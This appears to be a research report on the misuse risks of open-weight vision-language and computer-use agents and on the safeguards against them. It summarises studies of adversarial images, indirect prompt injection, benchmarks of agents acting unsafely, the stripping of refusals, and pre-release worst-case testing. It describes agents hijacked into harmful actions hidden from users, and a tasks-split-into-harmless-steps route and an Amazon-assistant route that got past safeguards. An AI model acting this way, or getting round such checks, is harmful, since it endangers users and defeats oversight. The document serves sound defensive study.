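Images prepared on open models can also mislead closed ones. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues altered 1,000 pictures so that people would see almost no change but models would describe something else. They tested the pictures on five recent closed models in August 2026. According to an AI judge, an average of 66.7% of the captions matched the false subject, ranging from 55.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In a smaller test on six slightly older closed models, filters meant to clean up images reduced the average only from 85.5% to 68.8%.

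This was a captioning test, so it does not show that such a picture could make an agent send money, though the picture could plausibly make a shopping agent mistake one product for another. The open models that Jia and colleagues used were all public by 2025, so withholding the weights of a new model would not prevent the attack.

Attacks that use written instructions transfer less well to the best-defended models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition supported by AISI, its US counterpart and several AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and every model was hijacked at least once. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Attacks that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL never worked on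 Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25 to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. Attacks that had worked on Opus worked 44 to 81% of the time on all the other models. Practising only on Qwen would therefore have given an attacker little help against Opus.

In the competition's computer-use scenarios, 3.13% of attempts succeeded, far below the 92% for pop-ups. The two figures measure different things, because the competition's figure includes every failed experiment by its participants, while Zhang and colleagues repeatedly ran finished pages on one small model.

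### RiOSWorld and the models of 2024 and 2025

*RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues) tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, three of them open, on 492 risky tasks in a virtual machine. In 254 tasks the risk comes from the environment, for example a phishing site, a pop-up or a false warning. In the other 238 it comes from the user. Some of these users are malicious, but others are careless, such as one who asks the agent to publish code that contains private access keys.

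The team used GPT-4o to judge from each agent's reasoning and actions whether it intended the risky act, and fixed rules to check whether it completed the act. On average, the agents showed unsafe intentions in 84.93% of tasks and completed the unsafe act in 59.64%. The open models were not clearly worse than the closed ones.

False text on the screen was especially effective, and agents completed the unsafe act in 88.9% of those tasks. The project page for *RiOSWorld* shows an agent that was asked to reopen a closed browser tab but first clicked where a false warning told it to. With fake sign-in pages, agents showed unsafe intentions in 84.9% of tasks but completed the unsafe act in only 20.5%. The agents' clumsiness may have protected some users here, and more capable agents could complete the act more often. Clumsiness also caused harm when agents trying to close an advertisement clicked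 on it by mistake.

The rates do not measure how often agents act unsafely in ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues favoured tasks that frequently triggered a risk, and made some risks easier to trigger because the agents were weak. They also counted solving a CAPTCHA without the user's permission as unsafe, though some users would not mind this.

### OS-BLIND and harmless requests

A reasonable request can still lead to harm. For example, a user might ask an agent to forward a document, forgetting that it contains passwords. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-BLIND, which tests such cases with 300 handwritten tasks in 12 categories, all with harmless instructions. In 159 tasks the danger is already on the screen, as with a phishing page. In the other 141, the agent causes the harm by carrying out the request.

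Each agent ran each task three times, and a task counted as harmful if any run caused harm. Submitting personal information to a phishing page counted as harm, but just opening the page did not. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks.

| Agent | Weights | Danger on screen | Harm from the agent's actions | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | Open | 99.4 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Open | 99.4 | 90.1 | 95.0 |
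| EvoCUA-8B | Open | 96.2 | 91.5 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5 directing Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Closed | 93.1 | 92.2 | 92.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Closed | 82.4 | 62.4 | 73.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Closed | 54.7 | 40.4 | 48.0 |

The open agents never explicitly refused. Scoring each task by the worst of its three runs raises all the figures, but not enough to change the overall conclusion. Opus caused harm in at least one run on 144 tasks and in all three runs on 89 of them, so between 36% and 42% of its individual runs caused harm.

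Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 73.0% to 92.7% in a multi-agent system, where GPT-5 divided each task into smaller steps that looked harmless on their own and Sonnet carried them out. To test whether this explained the increase, Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone. Sonnet caused harm on 27.9% of them when rerun with the original instructions, and on 79.1% when given the list of smaller steps instead. Larger steps helped somewhat, because they exposed more of the danger to the planning model. It refused 15 of 80 tasks when it had to describe the whole job at once, but only 5 when it divided the job into steps of two actions.

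Other failures came from misplaced trust. Both Claude models followed a project's instructions to run setup scripts and didn't read the scripts first. Opus also recognised a gambling site and still used it to write a guide to betting strategy. When either model refused, it nearly always did so at the first step, so it was unlikely to stop for a danger that appeared later.

### Protections for people who run agents

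Warnings to the agent are the easiest protection to add, but they do little for open models. On 50 of the hardest OS-BLIND tasks, an instruction to check for harm reduced Opus's rate from 100% to 50%, but UI-TARS's fell only from 96% to 90% and EvoCUA's stayed at 100%. In the pop-up tests, three different warnings left the screenshot agent slightly worse off. Warnings worked better in some text-based tests. *CounterSteer* found that protective instructions reduced the success rate of attacks prepared on other models from 25.4% to 7.0%. But persistent attackers can overcome a small improvement. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates that, for a very small Qwen model, a warning reduced an attacker's chance of success over ten attempts from 99.8% to 99.5%.

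A program that monitors the agent can do more. MirrorGuard checks the screen and the agent's reasoning at each step, and rewrites the reasoning if it detects a risk. It reduced EvoCUA's rate on the same 50 tasks from 100% to 24%, and UI-TARS's from 96% to 70%. It can't be used with Claude because it requires the user to have access to the model's raw reasoning. It also made EvoCUA refuse 17 of 36 ordinary tasks, which is too many for most office work.

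Limits outside the model still hold when an attack has fooled the agent. A person can run the agent on an isolated or virtual machine that has none of their personal files. The Comet attack could take over the PC because the browser could read and write local files. Zenity's researchers could not get Chrome's Gemini agent to tamper with local files. But isolation doesn't protect what the agent can reach from inside the machine. If it is signed in to WhatsApp there, it can still message all the user's contacts.

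The agent should therefore have only the accounts that a task needs, preferably separate ones with few permissions. Email access needs particular care because many services send sign-in codes by email. SC Media reports that Zenity made Anthropic's browser extension wait for emailed codes and use them to log in to accounts protected by a second security check. A list of permitted websites would also have blocked the pop-ups in Zhang and colleagues' tests, since every button led to an unfamiliar address, though the team did not test this.

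Requiring confirmation before a payment helps only if it covers every way to pay. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing an Amazon purchase, but the researchers then had Atlas prompt Amazon's own shopping assistant, which placed the order. A spending limit at the bank or shop would have applied to both routes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with such limits. The open-weight model Beam runs a vending business in the company's New York office, and the company's partner, Andon Labs, caps Beam's spending and requires a person to approve bank transfers.

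There is little direct evidence of how much these outside limits reduce harm. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* estimates that two kinds of monitor outside the model would hold an attacker's success over ten attempts to 30.7% and 7.7%, but these figures come from a simulation, not from tests with a real model. The limits also make an agent less convenient. Users who have to approve every message may prefer to write the messages themselves, or may stop reading them if there are dozens a day.

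## Which safeguards last after the weights are published

Spending caps, separate accounts and isolated machines help people who want their agent to behave safely, but a fraudster who downloads the same agent can leave them all out. A safeguard restrains the fraudster only if it comes with the downloaded files and is hard enough to undo. The table sorts safeguards by where they are applied.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What a hostile user has to do after the download |
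|---|---|---|
| Account checks, request filters, monitoring | The developer's servers | Nothing |
| Separate classifier | A second model, published alongside | Leave it out |
| Refusal training | The weights | Remove it, or download a copy from which someone else has removed it |
| Training against tampering, removal of learned knowledge | The weights | Retrain the model for somewhat longer |
| Knowledge missing from the training data | Nowhere | Teach it to the model, or put it in the prompt |

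### Filters and account checks

A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, screen their requests and close their accounts, but it loses these controls when others run the published weights themselves. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as very valuable but trivial for a user to disable. One example is Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from the French company Mistral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A school that runs an open model for its pupils could use Shieldstral to screen what goes in and out, but an extortionist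 using the same model to sort stolen files would not install it.

Filters still restrain many users of the largest open models, because few people can run those models themselves. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, since serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Everyone else has to use a hosting company, which can screen requests and close accounts much as the developer could. This works only if every host does it, and it doesn't prevent misuse of small agents that people can run at home, such as the open ones in Sun and colleagues' phone tests.

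### How easily refusals come off

Refusal training changes the weights, so its effects come with the download. Developers add it after the model has learned most of what it knows. It changes how the model responds to requests but leaves most of that knowledge in place, and people can reverse it cheaply.

In May 2026, Financial Times journalists removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using a publicly available tool and no specialist hardware, as The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports. The tool's maker told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

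He has an incentive to report large numbers, and download counts are a poor measure of use. The number of models is more credible. Casper and colleagues also report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Some have legitimate uses, such as simulating attacks on a company's own systems. But once someone publishes an altered copy, the people who download it don't need to know how to remove refusals. Google told the newspaper that the problem affects all open models and that it tests its own before launch.

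Removing a model's refusals can leave a few behind. After Anthropic stripped them from two of Z.AI's models, GLM-5.3 still refused 6% of harmful requests and the lighter GLM-5.3-Flash refused 14%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Flash also accepts images (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*), but the two models differ in size as well, so the gap is not evidence that refusals are harder to remove from a vision-language model. Either refusal rate would do little to stop a criminal who can rephrase a request. Developers therefore need to know what a model can do without its refusals, which worst-case tests are meant to measure.

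Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. Tse and colleagues warn that this can happen even with common, harmless datasets, so a clinic that adapts a model to its referral letters might end up with one that refuses less often than the original. Text-only tests may understate the damage. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), models fine-tuned on a narrow dataset of images and text had a misalignment score of about 71 on questions with images, but only 41 on text-only questions.

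Refusals are still worth having in an open model. Someone who angrily asks an agent to harass a former partner may not go to the trouble of finding a copy with the refusals removed. An agent may also decline a harmful step that its honest user had not noticed, though the open agents in OS-BLIND never explicitly did so.

### GLM-5.2, a model with little to remove

Some developers publish models that refuse very little in the first place. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

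The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found more refusals when it ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes 30 hacking requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of these, even when the testers added publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that required developing a working attack on a browser component. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested and less often than the other Chinese models.

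These results are consistent with each other if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to openly stated malice. Real attackers have no reason to state it, and the technical steps of an attack look much like those of a security test. The model therefore had almost no safeguards against such users to remove.

Z.AI delayed the successor, GLM-5.3, by two weeks for additional safety testing. But the security research firm Irregular found that the model refused none of the offensive tasks it was given, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI,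 but Irregular's result is consistent with theirs.

*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 takes in and produces only text, so its results don't directly measure how vision-language models behave, but they do show how much depends on the developer. Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of tricks that work across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can at least block those tricks on their own servers.

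### Refusing in words, complying with a click

Unlike a text-only model, a vision-language model can answer a request with a location in the image as well as with words, which leaves a gap in its safeguards. A computer-use agent gives such an answer every time it clicks. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse a request in words also refuse to answer it with a location.

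They converted three existing safety tests, covering direct harm, social bias and unsafe situations, into 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The two requests in each pair differed only in whether they called for a written answer or for a point or box on the picture. A model might, for example, decline to say which person in a photograph looks like a thief but draw a box around someone when asked to mark the thief.

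Depending on the kind of harm, the average refusal rate across five models was 31 to 59 percentage points lower when they answered by marking a point or box on an image than when they answered in writing. Adding safety instructions to the prompt did not close the gap. This fits the behaviour of GUI-Owl, which carried out tasks that, when asked, it could recognise as harmful.

As a remedy, Shayegani and colleagues fine-tune the model on refusals of harmful pointing requests, mixed with ordinary pointing tasks and harmless requests so that it does not start refusing everything. After this training, the model's internal activations for harmful requests moved closer to those it produces when it refuses, while those for harmless requests stayed where they were. A developer could do this before publishing an agent, and it would protect people who run the agent as published, but others could remove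 the new refusals as easily as the old ones.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A user can't recover knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea on biological knowledge that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several text-only models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens per model, and removed different documents from each model's training data.

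Their filter has two stages. A program first checks every document against a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the hazardous topics. About 92% of documents contain few enough of these terms to pass immediately. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 examples, scores the rest and removes those above a threshold. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the model's training.

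In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged. This took out 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. When the team used the classifier in the final phase, the share removed fell to 4.96%, because the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents.

The standard multiple-choice test of this kind of biology can overstate a model's knowledge, because a program that always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% right. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without being shown the others. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Filtering did not appear to lower their scores for general knowledge, common sense or reading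 comprehension.

The team then tried to teach the models the missing biology by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, updating the weights 10,000 times. The filtered models withstood this far better than models with safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

Ten thousand training steps is still not a large obstacle. The text amounts to about 0.06% of what the models saw in their original training, and a run took about 17 hours on two chips, or about $170 at an assumed $5 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues argue that obtaining the text could be the main obstacle, because the documents and questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to prepare, and truly dangerous material might need rarer expertise. Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Deep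 Ignorance*, are less sure that obtaining the data would hinder an attacker.

Filtering gave no protection when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, because the filtered models used the passage well. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage can also read it without a model, which limits the extra harm. That argument is reasonable for a few pages of biology but much weaker for a million stolen emails, which the criminal already has and needs help reading.

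### Other experiments with filtering

A smaller effect came out of Anthropic's attempt to filter text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The share of the above-chance score that remained was

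$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.67,$$

a reduction of a third. General knowledge, prose and code showed no significant loss. The unfiltered model knew little about the subject to begin with, and the team did not test whether retraining would restore what was missing.

The same experiment shows that choosing a filter is hard. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents took too much computation to run on the whole dataset, so the team tried using it only to recheck documents flagged by a lighter one. The resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filtering. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover such a failure only at the end of a long training run, and might have to start again.

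Removing individual tokens from training data may work better than removing whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a test of token removal with medicine as the subject. A filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters had roughly as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the most worrying models are far larger.

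Evidence from a widely used model is less favourable. OpenAI says in the documentation for its open-weight model that it filtered harmful content from the training data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge (Fortune, 2025). Casper and colleagues cite a later study that found filtering ineffective in that model. They cannot tell why, because developers rarely publish how much they removed. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies withhold such details for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

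### Whether filtering can work for reading and clicking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has worked poorly for general tendencies, such as producing insults or complying with harmful requests. Models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to harmful material to recognise it. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago similarly told the Financial Times that removing harmful material could leave models "naive" about malicious use.

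Reading a form is a general skill rather than a precise fact of this kind. Suppose a developer removes every bank statement from the training images so that the published model cannot extract account numbers from stolen ones. The model will still learn from invoices, timetables and tax forms that a number belongs to the label beside it, and it can apply this to a bank statement. If the developer removes those documents too, the model will be useless for bookkeeping. Filtering images by a word list would have the same problem, since "account number" and "date of birth" also appear on many harmless forms.

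Harmful and harmless uses of clicking are even harder to separate. An agent that sends an invoice and an agent that sends a threat both find the message box, type and press a button. Only the words and the recipient differ. A developer could remove recordings of people sending threats from the training data, but there are probably few of them, and an agent can learn to send threats without them.

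Some results suggest that gaps in training data weaken these skills. The small Qwen model that Patel and colleagues fine-tuned on one style of cheque did much worse on another. Fara1.5 handled email and calendars far better than its predecessor, which was trained only on public websites. A developer that left email and payments out of its agent's training would probably release an agent that handled them less well.

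Both gaps would be easy to close, however, because this kind of fine-tuning takes little computing and the examples require no rare expertise. Almost anyone can record an agent or a person filling in a form, and Ai2 has already published MolmoWeb's training data. This is the main difference from hazardous biology, where a shortage of good text may slow an attacker down. Leaving such examples out of training would also make the model less useful to the developer's honest customers, such as a bank that needs its software to read cheques.

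Filtering might do more against misuse that depends on facts. To locate a photograph, a model has to know what different places look like. If a developer removed place names and coordinates from the captions of ordinary street photographs, the model would probably locate fewer strangers' photographs to within a kilometre. But clues to places appear in a large share of all photographs, whereas the hazardous biology was in a few per cent of documents. The filter would also make the model worse at telling a traveller or a blind person where they are. None of the experiments above tested this kind of filter.

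Hacking falls in between. It depends on technical knowledge that a filter could find, but defenders use the same knowledge to repair their systems. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit a skill so closely tied to a beneficial one.

### Filtering images

Developers have long removed some images from training data, especially child sexual abuse material. This filtering is necessary for its own sake, and Casper and colleagues describe it as a widely recognised way to train safer models. But developers can learn little from it about how to keep a vision-language model from learning about a subject. Casper and colleagues list extending filtering to images and other languages as an unsolved problem, and O'Brien and colleagues name multimodal models as a topic for future work.

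Images are harder to filter than plain text. A word list cannot search a scanned page until other software has converted it to text, and it cannot search an unlabelled diagram at all. The word-list stage that cleared 92% of documents in *Deep Ignorance* would therefore not work on images alone. A developer could filter by captions, but captions often leave out what an image contains. Running a classifier on every image would take more computation.

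Many developers build a vision-language model by joining an image encoder to a finished language model and training the two further on images. Even if the language model was trained on carefully filtered text, it could learn some of the removed facts from scanned textbooks or slides at this later stage. The developer would have to filter both datasets to the same standard.

Vision-language models also offer more ways to supply missing information. A user can photograph a page instead of typing it out, and a computer-use agent can look things up by itself. The agent might still be worse at searching in a field it knows little about, as people are, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

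Filtering biology out of the training data does little to prevent most of the misuse that depends on reading and clicking, because the stolen contract, the victim's photographs or the comment box are already in the model's input. The filtering does not make a model any worse at sorting stolen files, for example. It may well still make open weights safer, and it is as worthwhile for large vision-language models as for text-only models, since both answer scientific questions.

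### Training against tampering and removing learned knowledge

Some researchers try to make safeguards in the weights harder to undo. One of the strongest methods, circuit breaking, trains the model to keep its original internal values on harmless text and to move them away from their original pattern on hazardous text, so that it can no longer process the hazardous subject coherently. A variant adds deliberate disturbances to the internal values during training, to prepare the model for later attempts to restore the knowledge.

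O'Brien and colleagues compared both methods with filtering. Before any retraining, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. Unlike filtering, it also made models resist answering hazardous biology questions when the prompt contained the answer. But further training on Wikipedia text, with no hazardous content, quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, so an honest user could remove the protection by accident.

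Combining filtering with circuit breaking worked best overall and resisted some attacks that defeated either method alone. No combination withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the answer in the prompt, which a determined user of an open model can easily do.

The team also tried to teach models false biology so that the models would answer wrongly but confidently. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

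Published claims about tamper-resistant training warrant caution. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to thousands of retraining examples or more, but independent testers have undone even the best methods within several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Testers have also focused on fine-tuning, but several other kinds of change to a model can weaken its safety, and a method that withstands one kind may fail against another.

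All these experiments used text. Circuit breaking would probably be hard to apply to a computer-use agent for the same reason as filtering. It needs examples of behavior to preserve and behavior to disrupt, and in biology the two differ in content. But recordings of an agent posting abusive comments would share most of their steps with recordings of an agent posting polite ones. Training could disrupt the model's ability to write abusive words, but a user could have the agent paste them in from elsewhere.

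### Parts a developer could hold back

A developer could also put the hazardous ability in a separate part and publish only the rest. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a version of this for closed models, in which the provider trains a model on filtered data, keeps the sensitive knowledge in a database and connects the two only for trusted customers. An open-weight developer could publish the filtered model and keep the database private. This seems promising for biology, though users could still collect their own documents. The skill of operating a screen can't be kept in a database, because it is spread through the weights.

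The developer could instead keep some of the model's layers on its own servers and let users run the others, so that nobody could use the complete model without the developer's cooperation. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part of a small model, and that nobody knows how much harder this becomes with a large one. The two parts would also have to exchange data for every token, which would slow down an agent that needs hundreds of steps. Users would need an internet connection and the developer's cooperation at each step, so they would lose two of the main benefits of having the weights. Encrypting the published part does not yet help, because current methods can practically run only models with tens of millions of parameters, and even the smallest of H Company's Holo3.1 agents has 800 million.

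A developer could publish a capable language model without its image encoder, leaving users with a text-only model. But other encoders, including CLIP's, are freely available, and the connector between an encoder and a language model is small compared with the language model. Someone with moderate resources could probably attach an encoder and train the combination to read documents, at least roughly. Teaching it to use a computer would take more work than training Fara1.5 did, because the model would start without that skill. Several models that already have the skill are open to download, so most people who wanted an agent would start from one of those.

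## How developers test a model before publishing its weights

Because capable agents are already free to download, a developer can argue that publishing another one changes little. Whether this is true depends on the release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Marginal risk is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it:

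$$\Delta R = E[\text{harm} \mid \text{release}] - E[\text{harm} \mid \text{no release}].$$

### What a developer has to estimate

For one kind of misuse, expected harm is roughly the number of attempts $N$, times the chance $p$ that an attempt succeeds, times the average damage $D$ of a success. Marginal risk is then

$$\Delta R = N_1 p_1 D_1 - N_0 p_0 D_0,$$

where 1 stands for the world with the release and 0 for the world without it.

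Suppose a developer has a new model that reads scans well, and worries that extortionists will use it to sort stolen files. The developer would need to know who could use this model but none of the existing ones, since those people add to the number of attempts. A gang that already runs Kimi K3, or has a stolen key to a closed model, gains only the difference in quality. The developer would also have to estimate how often gangs succeed with the old and new tools, and how much a typical victim loses. Companies could use the same model to find their own sensitive files and protect them before a theft. Doing so lowers $p_1$ or $D_1$, and if the effect is large enough, the release reduces harm overall.

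A developer can measure success rates on test tasks, but the other quantities depend on how strangers will behave. Developers who estimate marginal risk mostly compare their model's test scores with those of existing models, and treat a small difference in scores as a small marginal risk. However, Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still include no systematic comparison with existing tools.

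### How ten small steps add up

Such comparisons can mislead even when every number is right. In an invented example, criminals with existing tools succeed in 20 of every 100 attempts. Ten developers then each publish a model that adds four successes.

| Release | Successes before | Successes after | Rise over the previous model | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
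| Second | 24 | 28 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 28 | 32 | 4 | 12 |
| Fifth | 36 | 40 | 4 | 20 |
| Tenth | 56 | 60 | 4 | 40 |

If existing tools allow 20 successes and each of ten successive models adds four, a rule that permits any release adding fewer than five will pass all ten models, and successes will triple to 60. This is because each published model becomes one of the existing tools in the next developer's comparison. The later releases look safer in relative terms, since four more successes are a 20% increase on 20 but only a 7% increase on 56. If the developers had all measured from the original 20 and allowed a total rise of ten, the third release would have failed because it brought the rise to 12.

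The example holds the number of attempts at 100. If better tools also doubled the attempts, there would be 120 successes after the tenth release. If defenders then used the new models to prevent a quarter of these, 90 would remain.

A fixed baseline is hard to apply. The third developer would have to hold back a model that adds no more risk than either of the first two did, and this would achieve little if a competitor published an equivalent a month later. Somebody would also have to choose the baseline date. But without a fixed baseline, no developer has to consider the total risk added by successive releases.

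### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers used to judge open models mainly by how often they refused harmful requests, although other people can remove the refusals. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could and measured the result (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They used gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two text-only models, and focused on biology and hacking.

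The developers assumed an attacker who has skilled engineers, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They first removed the refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer expert questions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 problems from security competitions.

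One biology test, made up of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, shows why OpenAI altered the model first. The version it planned to publish scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored higher than human experts.

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed o3 and three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from the public version by bypassing its refusals.

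| Tests | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests at OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the best, and clearly so on one |
| Four biology tests with the nonprofit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web search |
| Security competition problems | Worse | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks | Neither succeeded without hints | Not compared |

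Extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so the training had no refusals to remove, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time. The team estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level problem to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many tries when searching published code for flaws, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

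In the biology comparison with other open models, OpenAI altered only gpt-oss. The other models could probably have scored higher with the same treatment, which would make gpt-oss's real contribution smaller. When the team compared the unaltered gpt-oss without web search, another open model scored about as well on most of the tests. But the team used fairly small training sets and simple harnesses, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. OpenAI had halved several biology datasets before training, but this made no substantial difference to the model's biology scores, unlike the much stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

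OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two questions behind the decision to publish. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that an attacker could not, in either domain. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI decided that it would not, though Wallace and colleagues accept that it may have added a little.

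The first question uses a fixed limit, while the second uses a moving baseline. Wallace and colleagues warn that if developers rely on the second alone, a series of releases could push open models to high or critical levels without any single large step. They recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI's test compares gpt-oss with "a moving target" and that the company made its decision under its own rules, without outside oversight. SecureBio and others helped OpenAI with the measurements, but nobody outside the company could have stopped the release. Özcan and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable tests. Those models then became part of the baseline for other developers' tests.

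Open models have since become much more capable, at least at hacking. In 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through a simulated network without hints. A year later, the open model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 in AISI's simulated attacks. The tests differ, so the size of the change is uncertain, but a developer that now releases a model because it is "no worse than existing open models" at hacking accepts far more risk than OpenAI did in 2025.

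### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Inkling and Inkling-Small, the open models from Thinking Machines, accept images and audio as well as text, so the company's tests are more relevant to vision-language models than OpenAI's were. Thinking Machines wanted to know whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether image and audio input, or the ease of running and customising the models, could make a harmful ability easier to use, even if the ability was not new.

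The company's own tests had three parts. The first tested what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered misuse more broadly, through direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the models acted as agents with tools. The third was the image and audio evaluation, which paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, image and audio. For example, a pair might use the same photograph of a passport, once with a request to help forge a similar one and once with a request to fill in a visa form. Such pairs show whether a model refuses too much as well as whether it refuses too little. In all three parts, both models' results were in line with those of other open models.

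Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI tried to make it break the company's rules on general misuse. Handshake AI tested how it treats vulnerable users, including in conversations about suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and the four kinds of weapon. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell it was being tested. None of them found abilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what existing open models allow. Those that examined safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker than the safeguards in existing open models.

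Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran them through its tests of weapons knowledge and hacking. These versions were comparable to existing open models and offered no new help. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines ran a broader set of tests than OpenAI did, but outsiders can check less of it. The company published its conclusions without scores and did not name the open models it used for comparison, so readers cannot tell whether Inkling was well below the best open models or just ahead of them. The company says that finding a model does not extend dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient", yet it based its own conclusion mostly on comparisons with models that people can already download.

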